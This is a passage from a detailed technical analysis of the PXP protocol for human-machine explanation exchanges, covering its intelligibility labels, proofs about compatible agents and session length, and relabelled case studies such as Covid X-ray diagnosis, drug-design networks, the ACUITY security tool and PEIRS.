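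Both versions set a weaker requirement than Michie's. He required an ultra-strong system to teach people to perform better, whereas a REVISE shows only that a person's view of one case has come to match the machine's. The 2022 position paper was closer to Michie's idea, because it described a human revision as one in which the machine's recommendations led the human to perform better later. An observer can't tell from the labels whether that happened, and would have to test the radiologist on new films.

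### Five imagined machines

Baskar and colleagues illustrate the differences with five imagined machines: lucky, obdurate, compliant, helpful and incomprehensible. For each machine, the table gives a session about film 7 that would fit its name under the formal rule (M is the machine and R is the radiologist). The last column uses the 2024 definitions, which apply within one session.

| Machine | Labels in order | One-way intelligible for the radiologist | One-way intelligible for the machine | Strong or ultra-strong |
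|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky | INIT (M), RATIFY (R), RATIFY (M), TERM (R) | Yes | Yes | Strong for both |
| Obdurate | INIT (M), REFUTE (R), REFUTE (M), REFUTE (R), TERM (M) | No | No | Neither |
| Compliant | INIT (M), REFUTE (R), REVISE (M), RATIFY (R), TERM (M) | Yes | Yes | Ultra-strong for the machine |
| Helpful | INIT (M), REVISE (R), RATIFY (M), TERM (R) | Yes | Yes | Ultra-strong for the radiologist, strong for the machine |
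| Incomprehensible | INIT (M), REJECT (R), TERM (M) | No | No | Neither |

The lucky, compliant and helpful machines all have two-way intelligible sessions, but for different reasons. The lucky machine gives the same diagnosis and reason as the radiologist on its first attempt. The compliant machine accepts a correction, and the helpful machine changes the radiologist's mind.

An exchange counts as strongly intelligible when both sides ratify immediately, but Srinivasan and colleagues in 2024 called this a "degenerate form" of strong intelligibility. Neither side has had to deal with an objection, so the session doesn't show what would happen if they disagreed. The labels also can't distinguish luck from skill, because a machine that guessed "pneumonia" and picked a stock phrase about the right lower lobe would leave the same record as one that had found the patch.

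The obdurate machine fails in the table, but it would pass if the radiologist gave in first. Suppose the radiologist responds to the machine's REFUTE by adopting the machine's view and sending REVISE. The machine then sends RATIFY because the radiologist now agrees with what it has said from the start. This session counts as two-way intelligible, even though the machine has used nothing the radiologist told it.

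Failing the definition doesn't show a lack of understanding either. A machine that keeps sending REFUTE may have a stored biopsy result, and the rules about oracles then forbid it to agree with a contrary diagnosis. A radiologist can send REJECT because she believes the film shows heart failure, even though she completely understands the machine's case for pneumonia. Calling that machine "incomprehensible" goes beyond what the REJECT label means.

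A machine that gives incomprehensible explanations might receive a REFUTE rather than a REJECT. Suppose it correctly diagnoses pneumonia in film 7 and gives a list of 4,000 pixel values as its reason. The radiologist makes the same diagnosis, but their explanation doesn't agree with the list, which they can't interpret. Under the formal rule, they send REFUTE if a second look at the film changes nothing. They would send the same label if they had understood the machine's explanation and found it wrong.

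### The conflict over refutation

The refutability axioms and the definition of intelligibility treat REFUTE differently. Under the axioms, every REFUTE in the obdurate machine's session shows that its sender understood the explanation it was refuting, but under the definition the session is not intelligible for either side.

The test for intelligibility can give odd results when someone refutes a mathematical proof. Srinivasan and colleagues note that explanations in mathematics are proofs, and that a mathematician can refute one by demonstrating an inconsistency. Suppose a referee works through a proof, finds that the twelfth step contradicts the fourth, and sends REFUTE. The author cannot repair the proof, and the session ends. The referee has probably understood the proof better than a colleague who skimmed it and sent RATIFY, but only the colleague's session would count as one-way intelligible.

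The Covid assessments show the same reversal. Under the refutability axiom of 2022, the 13 explanations that the radiologist faulted were intelligible, and the other 17 gave no information. The later definition can be applied by treating each assessment as a session that ended with the radiologist's first reply. The 17 explanations that the radiologist found sufficient would then have led to RATIFY, making those sessions one-way intelligible for the radiologist. The 13 objections would have been REFUTE or REJECT, so those sessions would not have counted as intelligible.

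In an earlier draft of the formal model, a single RATIFY, REFUTE or REVISE was enough to make a session one-way intelligible. The draft also separated "weak" two-way intelligibility, which allowed a REJECT, from "strong" two-way intelligibility, which did not. The later version stopped counting REFUTE and made the absence of REJECT part of the basic definition.

There is good reason to be strict, because a REFUTE label is much weaker evidence of understanding than the referee's refutation, which points to a fault that anyone can check. A radiologist given 4,000 pixel values can send REFUTE without understanding any of them, and an agent that receives a question mark in an opening message has to reply with REFUTE before there is any explanation to understand. Two agents could also exchange REFUTEs until they reach the repeat limit, each restating its own view without using the other's. If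 a single REFUTE were enough, that session would count as two-way intelligible. A RATIFY or REVISE at least shows that the sender's final explanation fits the one it received.

Leaving out REFUTE doesn't make the definition inconsistent with the axioms, since both give only sufficient conditions. Some sessions in which the agents understood each other will fail the definition, but no additional sessions will meet it. Baskar and colleagues prove a result along these lines that links the definitions to the axioms.

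The share of sessions that pass can be misleading if it is reported as the share of conversations that were intelligible. Two experts who understand each other's reasons perfectly but disagree about half of their cases would score no better than 50 per cent. Among compatible agents, the figure measures how often the two sides reach agreement, so a low score may reflect difficult cases or a stubborn expert. The definition would be less likely to mislead if researchers reported sessions that contain only REFUTEs separately, and checked by hand whether the objections dealt with what the other side had sent.

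### Ratifying without reading and giving in every time

The strict definition can still count an exchange as intelligible when one side hasn't read the other's explanation. Suppose a radiologist receives the machine's message about film 7 and clicks "agree" without reading the explanation. The software copies the machine's diagnosis and reason into the reply as the radiologist's own, and labels it RATIFY. The machine ratifies in return. The record is identical to the lucky machine's, so the exchange counts as two-way intelligible, and as strongly intelligible for both sides.

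The rules require each agent to produce its own prediction and explanation before comparing them with the other agent's. A programmer can check that a machine does this, but the protocol has no way to check that a person does. The assumption that the agents are compatible doesn't rule out copying. Copying the machine's message is the easiest way to satisfy that assumption, because two identical answers will pass any sensible test on both sides.

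A session with a more deferential radiologist would get an even higher grade. Suppose the radiologist first decides that the white patch is behind the heart, sees that the machine has put it in the right lower lobe, and adopts the machine's answer without looking at the film again. Because the radiologist changed their answer to match the machine's, the label is REVISE and the session is ultra-strong for the radiologist. An observer would mistake it for the session with the helpful machine. Michie reserved the ultra-strong grade for machines that teach, but nobody learned anything about X-rays in this session.

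The corresponding fault on the other side is a machine that accepts every correction. On a chest X-ray, the patient's right lung normally appears on the left of the picture, and a tired radiologist could mix up the two. Suppose the machine correctly reports a white patch in the right lower lobe, and the radiologist sends:

(REFUTE, (film 7, pneumonia, white patch in left lower lobe))

The machine stores this as a special exception for film 7 and replies:

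(REVISE, (film 7, pneumonia, white patch in left lower lobe))

The radiologist ratifies the machine's answer, and the session is two-way intelligible and ultra-strong for the machine, even though both are now wrong about where the patch is. The next morning, a second radiologist looks at the same film and corrects the machine. It again accepts the correction and changes its answer back to the right lower lobe. This session gets the same grades as the first, although the two reached opposite conclusions and the machine didn't weigh the evidence in either.

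Such a machine needs almost no ability. Its LEARN function can save the last correction for each film, and PREDICT and EXPLAIN can return it. The saved corrections form a table like Thompson's, except that the radiologists fill it in. The machine could still pass every session in which a person refuted its first answer.

The machine-performance axiom requires an actual improvement, but the formal model treats a REVISE as that improvement. This works only if performance is measured by agreement with the other side. An exchange can therefore count as intelligible even when the machine accepts a wrong correction, which raises its measured performance but makes it less accurate.

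Both cases are a problem for the step from labels to axioms. Under the axioms, anyone who really ratifies an explanation, or really uses it to improve, must have understood it, which is plausible. But a label is only the result of comparing two sets of answers, and it is the same whether a matching answer came from understanding or copying. The five imagined machines are easy to tell apart because their names describe what produced the labels. An observer with only the labels would not know this, but could establish whether the two sides agreed and, under the formal rule, which of them changed to reach full agreement.

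The observer needs more evidence to tell whether the radiologist and the machine understood each other. The radiologist could record a diagnosis before seeing the machine's, which would separate independent agreement from copying. The observer could also show the machine a similar film after a correction to see whether the correction carried over. A more direct check would be to put deliberate mistakes in some of the messages. A radiologist who reads the explanations should object to a false one, and a machine that weighs corrections should resist a bad one. If only the explanation is false, either of them should usually respond with REFUTE, and a session that ended there would not meet the definition.

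## What can be proved about a session

Labels are weak evidence of understanding, but the agents choose them by strict rules. Baskar and colleagues use those rules to prove results about when a session must end, how the definition of intelligibility relates to the axioms, and what agreement implies when one side has consulted the oracle. Most of these results hold only for compatible agents.

### Compatible agents

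Two agents are compatible in a session if their comparisons always give the same results. Suppose agent m sends predictions yₘ and explanations eₘ, and agent n sends yₙ and eₙ. Compatibility requires that, for all of these:

MATCHₘ(yₘ, yₙ) = MATCHₙ(yₙ, yₘ)

AGREEₘ(eₘ, eₙ) = AGREEₙ(eₙ, eₘ)

Compatible agents can disagree about a film, as long as they reach the same judgment about whether they disagree. The definition of compatibility covers only the predictions and explanations they send, so a machine and a radiologist could be compatible on film 7 and incompatible on film 8.

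Giving both sides the same AGREE function doesn't guarantee compatibility. Suppose each side accepts the other's explanation if its own includes everything the other mentions. The machine's explanation is a white patch, and the radiologist's is a white patch and fluid. The radiologist accepts the machine's explanation, but the machine doesn't accept the radiologist's. Baskar and colleagues require MATCH, but not AGREE, to give the same result in either order. They suggest that agents could establish common ground in a preliminary exchange outside the protocol.

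The assumption removes half of the protocol's rules for choosing among the four main labels. Five labels can call for a reply (INIT and the four main ones), and the tests can come out in six ways, because g₂ and g₃ each divide according to whether g′ is true. That gives 30 rules, of which 15 can never apply between compatible agents. The remaining replies are:

| Label received | Possible replies in general | Possible replies between compatible agents |
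|---|---|---|
| INIT | RATIFY, REVISE, REFUTE, REJECT, TERM | RATIFY, REVISE, REFUTE, REJECT, TERM |
| REFUTE | RATIFY, REVISE, REFUTE, REJECT, TERM | RATIFY, REVISE, REFUTE, REJECT, TERM |
| REVISE | RATIFY, REVISE, REFUTE, REJECT, TERM | RATIFY, TERM |
| RATIFY | RATIFY, REVISE, REFUTE, REJECT, TERM | RATIFY, TERM |
| REJECT | RATIFY, REVISE, REFUTE, REJECT, TERM | REJECT, TERM |

To prove this, suppose the radiologist answers the machine with RATIFY, having found that the predictions match and the explanations agree. The machine's model hasn't changed since it sent its message, so it compares the same predictions and explanations, and compatibility guarantees the same results. It can therefore only reply with RATIFY or end the session with TERM. The argument for REVISE is the same, except that it uses the radiologist's updated prediction and explanation, which g′ has already compared with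 the machine's. After a REJECT, both comparisons fail for both sides, so the only possible replies are REJECT and TERM.

This argument assumes that an agent whose model hasn't changed will give the same prediction and explanation twice. That is true by definition in the formal model, where PREDICT and EXPLAIN are mathematical functions. It may not be true of a tired radiologist, or of a language model that picks its words partly at random.

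The same reasoning restricts the replies to REFUTE more than the table does. An agent sends an ordinary REFUTE after finding that its prediction and explanation do not both fit the other agent's. A compatible agent would find the same, so it cannot reply with RATIFY. The exception is a REFUTE that answers an opening question mark, because its sender had nothing to compare.

A session between compatible agents therefore starts with an INIT, followed by zero or more REFUTEs. The two sides may then reach agreement, with a REVISE or RATIFY and perhaps more RATIFYs, or they may start exchanging REJECTs. Either side can close the session at any stage.

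### Sessions that never end

Incompatible agents can exchange different labels in a cycle that never ends. Suppose that the machine and the radiologist both diagnose pneumonia in film 7. The machine's explanation is "white patch in right lower lobe", and the radiologist's is "round white patch in right lower lobe". The machine's AGREE compares only the kind of finding and its place, but the radiologist also requires the shape to be the same. The session then goes as follows:

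1. The machine opens with INIT.
2. The radiologist finds that the explanations do not agree, looks at the film again, keeps the same view and sends REFUTE.
3. The machine finds that everything agrees and sends RATIFY, with its own explanation.
4. The radiologist finds that the explanation still doesn't mention the shape and sends REFUTE again.

Steps 3 and 4 can repeat indefinitely. The radiologist is never persuaded, and the machine never runs LEARN because, by its own tests, there is nothing to learn. Either side could send TERM, but the basic rules don't require it.

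Compatible agents can also continue indefinitely, but only by repeating the same label. They can keep answering RATIFY with RATIFY or REJECT with REJECT, or they can keep sending REFUTE.

### A limit on repetition

To guarantee that a session ends, Baskar and colleagues define a modified protocol, PXP(k), which allows each repeating step at most k times in a session. The four repeating steps are answering RATIFY with RATIFY, REJECT with REJECT, and REFUTE with REFUTE, which counts as two steps because it can happen under g₂ or g₃. An agent that has no repeats left sends TERM instead.

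The proof that every session between compatible agents then ends uses a diagram in which each label is a point, with an arrow to every possible reply. Apart from arrows from a label back to itself, they all run in one direction. The longest route is INIT, REFUTE, REVISE, RATIFY, TERM, and a side branch leads through REJECT to TERM. A session can't return to a label it has left, so it could continue forever only by repeating the same label, which the limit prevents.

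The rules also limit the length of a session. The longest possible session has one INIT, an initial REFUTE with up to 2k repeats, one REVISE, an initial RATIFY with up to k repeats, and one TERM. This adds up to 3k + 5 messages, which is 8 when k is 1 and 20 when k is 5.

The theorem guarantees that the session ends, but not that it ends in agreement. If k is small, a session may end just before one side would have been persuaded, while a large k lets two agents who won't change their minds repeat themselves for longer. Because k limits the number of messages and not the time between them, a session can still take a long time if the radiologist is away or LEARN runs slowly.

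The earlier bounded protocol, in *A Protocol for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Learn and Explain*, had a stricter limit. An agent had to answer RATIFY or REJECT with TERM, and only REFUTE could repeat. A session could therefore never be two-way intelligible if the radiologist ratified the machine's opening message. The later version allows the machine to ratify in return.

No value of k in PXP(k) will stop the incompatible pair that disagreed about the shape of the patch, because their labels alternate between REFUTE and RATIFY, so no message ever gets a reply with the same label. The earlier draft left open whether incompatible agents could have bounded sessions. A limit on the total number of messages would end any session, although it might cut off a useful exchange. It would not make the labels easier to interpret. For example, the machine ratifies an explanation while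 the radiologist is still objecting to the machine's own explanation.

### From labels to axioms

Another result is that if a session is one-way intelligible for the radiologist, the axioms imply that the machine's explanation was intelligible to the radiologist. In such a session, either the radiologist ratified the explanation or the explanation improved the radiologist's performance, and these are the conditions of the human-confirmation and human-performance axioms. The same is true for the machine, with the roles reversed.

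The result depends on what Baskar and colleagues call actuation constraints. There are two for each side:

- If an agent's prediction matches the other side's and its explanation agrees with the other side's, the agent ratifies the other side's explanation.
- If at least one of these comparisons was false before the agent ran LEARN, and both are true afterwards, the agent's performance has improved.

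For a machine m and a human h, the second constraint on the machine has this form, where y′ₘ and e′ₘ are the machine's prediction and explanation after it runs LEARN:

If MATCHₘ(yₘ, yₕ) ∧ AGREEₘ(eₘ, eₕ) is false and MATCHₘ(y′ₘ, yₕ) ∧ AGREEₘ(e′ₘ, eₕ) is true, then the machine's performance improves.

With these constraints, the proof is short. A session that is one-way intelligible for an agent contains at least one RATIFY or REVISE from that agent. An agent sends RATIFY only when both comparisons are true, which by the first constraint implies that it has ratified the other side's explanation. It sends REVISE only when a comparison that had failed now succeeds, which by the second constraint implies improved performance. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the constraints and is only as reliable as they are.

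The second constraint is much stronger than the first, and it fails whenever an agent changes a correct answer to match a wrong one. Suppose a machine and a radiologist assess 100 films, and each film shows either pneumonia or a tumour. The machine is right about 90 of them and the radiologist about 80. They give different diagnoses for 22 films but always agree on the finding. The radiologist refutes the machine's diagnosis on each of these 22 films, and the machine revises every time:

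| Who was right at first | Number of films | Machine before revision | Machine after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 74 | Right | Right |
| Only the machine | 16 | Right | Wrong |
| Only the radiologist | 6 | Wrong | Right |
| Neither | 4 | Wrong | Wrong |

The machine corrected six diagnoses and changed 16 from right to wrong, so the number it got right fell from 90 to 80, even though the constraint implies 22 improvements. Because the machine always adopted the radiologist's diagnosis, it is now exactly as accurate as the radiologist.

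The constraints on the two sides also conflict if performance means accuracy. Suppose the machine diagnoses pneumonia in film 7 and the radiologist diagnoses a tumour. The machine's performance counts as improved if it changes its diagnosis to a tumour, and so does the radiologist's if they change theirs to pneumonia. But at most one of these changes can replace a wrong diagnosis with a right one.

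Measuring performance by agreement with the other side removes the conflict. A designer who wants "improvement" to mean accuracy could instead count a REVISE as an improvement only when a test such as a biopsy shows that the old diagnosis was wrong and the new one is right. The proof would then cover fewer sessions, and checking for improvement would require an oracle, in this case the test.

### When one agent has asked the oracle

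The result about the oracle is a guarantee about correct predictions, and it lets two agents divide the oracle queries between them. Baskar and colleagues prove it for compatible agents whose MATCH functions are transitive.

Suppose m asked the oracle about a case and received the prediction y, and m and n then ended the session in full agreement. The rule about oracles requires m's own prediction, yₘ, to match y. Full agreement means yₘ also matches n's prediction, yₙ. By transitivity, y matches yₙ, and compatibility ensures that n's own test gives the same result.

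The draft's version of this result required MATCH to mean exact equality. Transitivity is a weaker requirement, but a numerical tolerance still fails it, as it did for the estimates of cloudy lung. Suppose now that the agents estimate the width of a tumour in centimetres, and two estimates match if they differ by no more than 0.5. The values are:

| Source | Width in centimetres | Difference from the oracle |
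|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.0 | 0 |
| Agent m | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Agent n | 1.8 | 0.8 |

If the explanations agree, n ratifies m's prediction, even though n's own prediction doesn't match the oracle's. The agents are compatible because they use the same symmetric test, so transitivity is the only condition that fails.

If m is within 0.5 of the oracle and n is within 0.5 of m, then n is still guaranteed to be within 1.0 of the oracle. A designer who needs both agents to be within 0.5 of the correct width could therefore set the tolerance to 0.25. Alternatively, sorting widths into fixed bands would make MATCH transitive, but two almost identical widths on either side of a boundary would no longer match.

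Even with a transitive MATCH, the guarantee for n may not outlast the session. The oracle rule restricts LEARN only when the agent's store contains an answer that came directly from the oracle. Agent n's store contains only a message from m, so n can change its prediction the next time it runs LEARN. This could happen immediately, because an agent that receives TERM runs LEARN once more. If the prediction has to stay correct, m should tell n that it came from the oracle, but PXP messages have no place for this.

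### Translating a dialogue model

Baskar and colleagues also compare PXP with a richer model of conversation. In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues used transcripts of interactions to draw a graph of the moves in a dialogue between a questioner and an explainer. The questioner can ask for an explanation, affirm it or argue with it. The explainer can explain, affirm what the questioner says, or respond to a question with a question.

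Baskar and colleagues leave out the last of these moves, which in the graph is an edge from "question stated" back to itself. They then show that every remaining conversation of a given number of steps has a counterpart in PXP with at most that many steps, provided the protocol allows enough repeats. Some of the shorter conversations translate like this (Q is the questioner and E is the explainer):

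| Conversation | Labels in order |
|---|---|
| E explains | INIT (E), TERM (E) |
| Q asks, and E explains | INIT (Q), REFUTE (E), TERM (E) |
| E explains, and Q affirms | INIT (E), then RATIFY, REVISE or REFUTE (Q), TERM (E) |
| E explains, Q argues, and E affirms the argument | INIT (E), REFUTE (Q), then RATIFY, REVISE or REFUTE (E), TERM (Q) |

They leave out the returned question because a PXP agent has nothing to ask after the opening message. They attribute this limit to MATCH and AGREE returning only true or false.

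The translation is loose, since it can turn an affirmation into a REFUTE. This is hard to avoid when the conversation continues, because between compatible agents RATIFY and REVISE can lead only to RATIFY or TERM, so the translation has to use REFUTE to keep the session open. A conversation in which a patient accepts each answer and asks a follow-up question would become a series of objections.

The result proves that a sequence of labels exists for each conversation, but not that agents would produce it by running their own tests. Some of the sequences are impossible between compatible agents. In the last row of the table, for example, E cannot reply to Q's REFUTE with RATIFY, because Q has just found that their predictions, their explanations or both do not fit.

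The paper is also inconsistent about what the translation achieves. It says that all the interactions are two-way intelligible, but then says that some conversations lead to sessions that are not even one-way intelligible. The second statement is correct, because the first row of the table contains no RATIFY or REVISE. The paper also says that the dialogue model has no counterpart for an explainer who sends REVISE, although its translation uses REVISE for an explainer who affirms an argument.

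### When a REFUTE follows a REVISE

A more serious inconsistency concerns replies to REVISE. In the proofs, compatible agents can reply only with RATIFY or TERM, but in several example sequences in the paper's 2024 revision, REFUTE follows REVISE. A longer session with the compliant machine begins with INIT, REFUTE, REVISE, REFUTE and REVISE, and continues this pattern until the human ratifies. In a longer session with the helpful machine, the human revises, the machine refutes, the human revises again, and the machine ratifies. Baskar and colleagues class both sessions as two-way intelligible, even though their definition applies only to compatible agents.

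The limit in PXP(k) doesn't cover these sequences either. It applies only when a message replies to another with the same label, so if REFUTE can follow REVISE, the two can alternate indefinitely whatever the value of k. A case study of a medical system nevertheless describes repeated pairs of REFUTE and REVISE as within the scope of PXP(k) if k is large enough.

Keeping the other formal rules unchanged means dropping the assumption of compatibility. The machine would then send REVISE because its own tests showed full agreement, and the human would send REFUTE because theirs did not. The protocol would no longer guarantee that sessions end, and the result about the oracle would no longer hold.

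It would also only partly explain the examples. If the human repeated the same objection after the machine's REVISE, the machine would reply with RATIFY, because its new prediction and explanation already fit that objection by its own tests. It could send a second REVISE only if the human's prediction or explanation had changed. In the examples, the machine seems to correct part of its answer, and the human then asks it to correct the rest.

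That kind of exchange requires a weaker definition of REVISE. An agent would send it after any change to its prediction or explanation, even if the other side still had grounds to object. The agents could then remain compatible, and the result about the oracle would still hold because it depends on final agreement, not on the labels that led to it. The protocol would need a limit on the number of REVISEs to guarantee that a session ends. The proof could also no longer infer improved performance from a REVISE, because a REVISE would not imply that both comparisons were true.

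In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Baskar and colleagues again describe conditions under which sessions are bounded, but they mention no change to compatibility or to the meaning of REVISE. Anyone building a system from the formal model has to choose between the strict REVISE in the proofs and the looser one in the examples, because the two give different guarantees.

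## Earlier human-machine systems described with the protocol

In 2023, before anyone had built a system that ran PXP, Baskar and colleagues applied its labels to four existing systems: the Covid X-ray system, neural networks for drug design, a cybersecurity tool called ACUITY, and PEIRS, a hospital program from the early 1990s that wrote comments on laboratory tests. None of these systems computed MATCH or AGREE, so they worked from published results and logs and decided afterwards which label each action most resembled.

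The table shows the labels they assigned and the verdicts that follow from their definition of intelligibility (H is the human and M is the machine):

| System | Labels in order | Intelligible for |
|---|---|---|
| Covid X-rays | INIT (M), then RATIFY, REFUTE or REJECT (H), TERM | The human, in 17 of 30 sessions |
| Drug design | INIT (H), then REVISE or REFUTE (M), TERM | The machine, on 71 of 73 datasets with one kind of network and 63 with another |
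| ACUITY | INIT (H), REVISE (M), REFUTE (H), REVISE (M), then RATIFY or REFUTE (H), TERM (H) | Both, if the expert ends with RATIFY |
| PEIRS, when the pathologist makes a correction | INIT (M), REFUTE (H), REVISE (M), RATIFY (H), TERM | Both |

### Covid X-rays

Khincha, Krishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing and Evaluating an Explainable Model for COVID-19 Diagnosis from Chest X-rays*, tested their combination of neural networks and a decision tree on 328 images, 30 of which showed Covid. The combination was right 97.3 per cent of the time, compared with 98.5 per cent for a single network that went straight from image to diagnosis, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because so few images showed Covid, a program that always answered "not Covid" would have been right 91 per cent of the time. The combination found 23 of the 30 Covid cases and the single network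 found 26.

To test the explanations, the researchers showed 30 X-rays to a radiologist from Britain's National Health Service through a web form. The radiologist entered a diagnosis before seeing the machine's, so this first diagnosis could not be copied from it. The radiologist then rated two explanations, one a text based on the decision tree and the other a heat map of the areas that influenced one of the networks. For comparison, the form also showed a plain table of the networks' estimates and an outline of the lungs, neither of which explained the diagnosis.

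The radiologist found the text at least somewhat useful for 18 images. For 13 of these it was more useful than the plain table, and it was never less useful. The radiologist found the heat maps at least somewhat useful for 21 images, but preferred the outline of the lungs for eight of these and the heat map for only five. The relabelling covers only the text, so the labels don't show that the heat maps did worse.

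Baskar and colleagues used a later table of the same radiologist's opinions, which classed each text explanation as sufficient, incomplete or incorrect:

| Explanation | Diagnosis correct | Diagnosis wrong | Radiologist unsure | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 17 | 0 | 0 | RATIFY |
| Incomplete | 1 | 3 | 1 | REFUTE |
| Incorrect | 3 | 2 | 3 | REJECT for the 2 wrong diagnoses, REFUTE for the other 6 |

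A sufficient explanation of a correct diagnosis became a RATIFY. An incomplete explanation became a REFUTE, whatever the radiologist thought of the diagnosis. An incorrect explanation became a REFUTE if the diagnosis was correct or the radiologist was unsure about it, provided they explained what was wrong. It became a REJECT if the diagnosis was also wrong and the radiologist offered no clarification. This gave 17 RATIFYs, 11 REFUTEs and two REJECTs.

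The formal rule would give different totals. If an incomplete explanation counts as a disagreement, the three incomplete explanations of wrong diagnoses fail both comparisons, so the number of REJECTs rises from two to five. The four images about which the radiologist was unsure get no label, because MATCH has to return true or false. That leaves only four REFUTEs. The 17 RATIFYs and the number of sessions that count as intelligible for the radiologist stay the same.

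The choice of rating scale also matters. In 2020, Khincha and colleagues reported that the radiologist found 17 of the text explanations useful, one somewhat useful and 12 not useful, which doesn't correspond to the later split into 17, five and eight. A radiologist could find an incomplete explanation useful, or a correct one useless. The figures for the diagnoses also differ. In the 2020 results, the radiologist agreed with the machine on 19 images, disagreed on six and was unsure about five, while the later table gives 21, five and four. The radiologist may have changed their mind about an image or two after seeing the machine's answer. If so, a RATIFY in the relabelled record might really have been a REVISE.

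Every exchange stopped after one reply because the form only collected ratings and was not connected to the networks or the tree. The tree returned "Covid" whenever the estimated probability of air-space opacification was above 0.5, so the radiologist's objection about the right upper lobe concerned an estimate that could have changed the verdict on its own. But someone would have had to retrain the network to use the objection. Khincha and colleagues called for a continuous dialogue between clinicians and the developers of such models, but the developers would still have to make the corrections.

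### Chemical knowledge for neural networks

In the drug-design case, the information went from people to the machine. Dash, Srinivasan and Baskar (2021), in *Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge into GNNs using Mode-Directed Inverse Entailment*, used 73 datasets from the US National Cancer Institute, averaging about 3,000 compounds each. The graph neural networks had to predict how well a compound would inhibit cancer cell growth.

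A network without chemical knowledge received only a molecule's atoms and bonds. To add the knowledge, the researchers used a logic program containing the chemists' definitions to derive further facts about each molecule, such as that six of its atoms form a benzene ring or that two rings share atoms. They converted each molecule's facts into a graph and trained networks on the graphs. Across the five network designs they tried, the added knowledge improved predictions on between 59 and 63 of the datasets, typically raising accuracy by 5 to 8 per cent. The figure of 63 in the relabelled record is therefore for the best of the five designs, while the figure of 71 is for a simpler kind of network.

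There is also good evidence that whether a machine can use a message depends on how people encode it. In an earlier method, the same team had marked each atom with the structures it belonged to. This lost information about naphthalene, which consists of two benzene rings joined along one side. The two atoms on that side belong to both rings, but their marks recorded only that they were in a benzene ring. The new graphs represented each ring separately. Given the same chemical knowledge, networks made better predictions with the new graphs than with the old marks on 52 to 61 datasets, depending on the network.

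To describe the experiment as a session, Baskar and colleagues treated a whole dataset as a single case. The labels then follow in four steps:

1. The human sends an INIT with the known result for every molecule and, as the explanation, the list of facts about each one.
2. The machine already has a model that reproduces these results but doesn't use the chemical knowledge. It could be a simple look-up table.
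3. The predictions therefore match and the explanations do not agree.
4. The machine sends REVISE if the added knowledge improves its performance, and REFUTE if it does not.

These labels lead to the same conclusion as the machine-performance axiom, that the machine understood the human's knowledge wherever its predictions improved.

The session is mostly imaginary. The researchers trained separate networks and compared their accuracy, so nobody revised a model in response to a message. The human's "explanation" is a list of everything the definitions imply about a molecule, most of which may have nothing to do with cancer cells, and no chemist explained why a particular compound worked. The machine had no explanation to give, and Baskar and colleagues acknowledge that a chemist could not understand the trained networks. The formal rule allows a REVISE only when the machine's new explanation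 agrees with the human's, but here better predictions replaced that test.

The REFUTE label fits even less well. A network that does no better after receiving some definitions hasn't objected to them.

Baskar and colleagues suggest a clearer example of a machine objecting to a human explanation. In 2004, a "robot scientist", which planned and ran its own laboratory experiments, found that an accepted account of yeast metabolism was incomplete. Baskar and colleagues conjecture that the exchange would be one-way intelligible if written as the sequence INIT (H), REFUTE (M), TERM. But their definition requires a RATIFY or REVISE, which this sequence lacks. The case fits the machine-refutability axiom instead.

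### A security expert and a rule learner

ACUITY comes closer to a real exchange, because the expert can respond to the machine's explanation and get a new one. *Towards expert-guided elucidation of cyber attacks through interactive inductive logic programming* (Ray and Moyle, 2021) describes the system, which is designed to help security experts explain unusual events in very large sets of records. Ray and Moyle tested it on data from a small business network with a laptop infected by CryptoWall, ransomware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment.

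The expert selects an event, and the system proposes a logical rule to explain it. The expert can accept the rule or choose from several kinds of correction, such as supplying a counter-example or adding a constraint. Baskar and colleagues label the choice of an event INIT, acceptance RATIFY and every kind of correction REFUTE. They obtained logs from Steve Moyle, and one session went like this:

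| Expert's action | Labels |
|---|---|
| Enters an event to be explained | INIT (H), REVISE (M) |
| Rebuts the proposed rule | REFUTE (H), REVISE (M) |
| Chooses "none" to finish | RATIFY (H), TERM (H) or REFUTE (H), TERM (H) |

The machine's first label is REVISE because it builds a rule to fit the expert's event. The expert finds the rule wrong and rebuts it, which adds a counter-example. The protocol labels this REFUTE, as it does a simple constraint, even though a counter-example is stronger evidence of understanding than a bare REFUTE. In a second session, the expert enters the same event again, imposes another constraint, and runs a query that has no label in the protocol.

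The second REVISE in the table depends on an assumption about when ACUITY builds rules. ACUITY runs on Aleph, a rule-learning program that Srinivasan wrote. Aleph builds a rule as soon as the expert enters an event, but when the expert corrects a rule, it stores the correction and builds a new rule only on demand. Baskar and colleagues assumed instead that it built one after every correction. This is a small change to the software, and they argue that it doesn't affect correctness. But the REVISE after the rebuttal is therefore what an altered ACUITY would have sent, and the expert may not have seen it before finishing.

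The session was two-way intelligible if the expert chose "none" in the last line of the table because they were satisfied. If they chose it because they had given up, only the machine met the definition. The menu choice doesn't show which reason applied, so an observer would have to ask the expert.

*XAI Human-Machine collaboration applied to network security* (2024) describes a later session with a clearer ending, in which an expert used ACUITY to explain a pattern of four network events that one device had produced 18 times in a day. After choosing the pattern, the expert rebutted the first rule, added a counter-example to refute another, imposed three constraints along the way and accepted the result. Under the same mapping, these seven actions would be an INIT, five REFUTEs and a RATIFY. The accepted rule included a connection to a particular cloud server at ten minutes past the hour.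 The device's developers then confirmed to the researchers that its code contained an instruction to make that connection.

That check is better evidence than any of the labels, because it did not depend on whether the expert and the machine agreed. It covers one pattern on one device, and the researchers had chosen a device with simple, repetitive behaviour. The expert had also given the system a definition of "beaconing", which means contacting a central server at regular times. *XAI Human-Machine collaboration applied to network security* cites the 2022 position paper and concludes that the system doesn't yet meet that paper's two-way standard, because the machine cannot refute the expert.

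### How PEIRS learned from corrections

PEIRS (Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System), at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, added comments to the results of thyroid, blood-gas and other laboratory tests to help doctors interpret them. A pathologist read the comments and corrected any that were wrong. PEIRS used a method called ripple-down rules to turn each correction into a new rule, without the pathologist having to write code.

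The method keeps rules in a tree of exceptions. According to the lecture slides *Ripple Down Rules*, a case starts at the top and works its way down, and the last rule that it satisfies supplies the conclusion. A small invented example uses TSH, a hormone that is usually high when the thyroid is underactive. Suppose the program has two rules:

- **Rule 0:** Make no comment on any sample.
- **Rule 1, an exception to rule 0:** If TSH is high, write "possible underactive thyroid".

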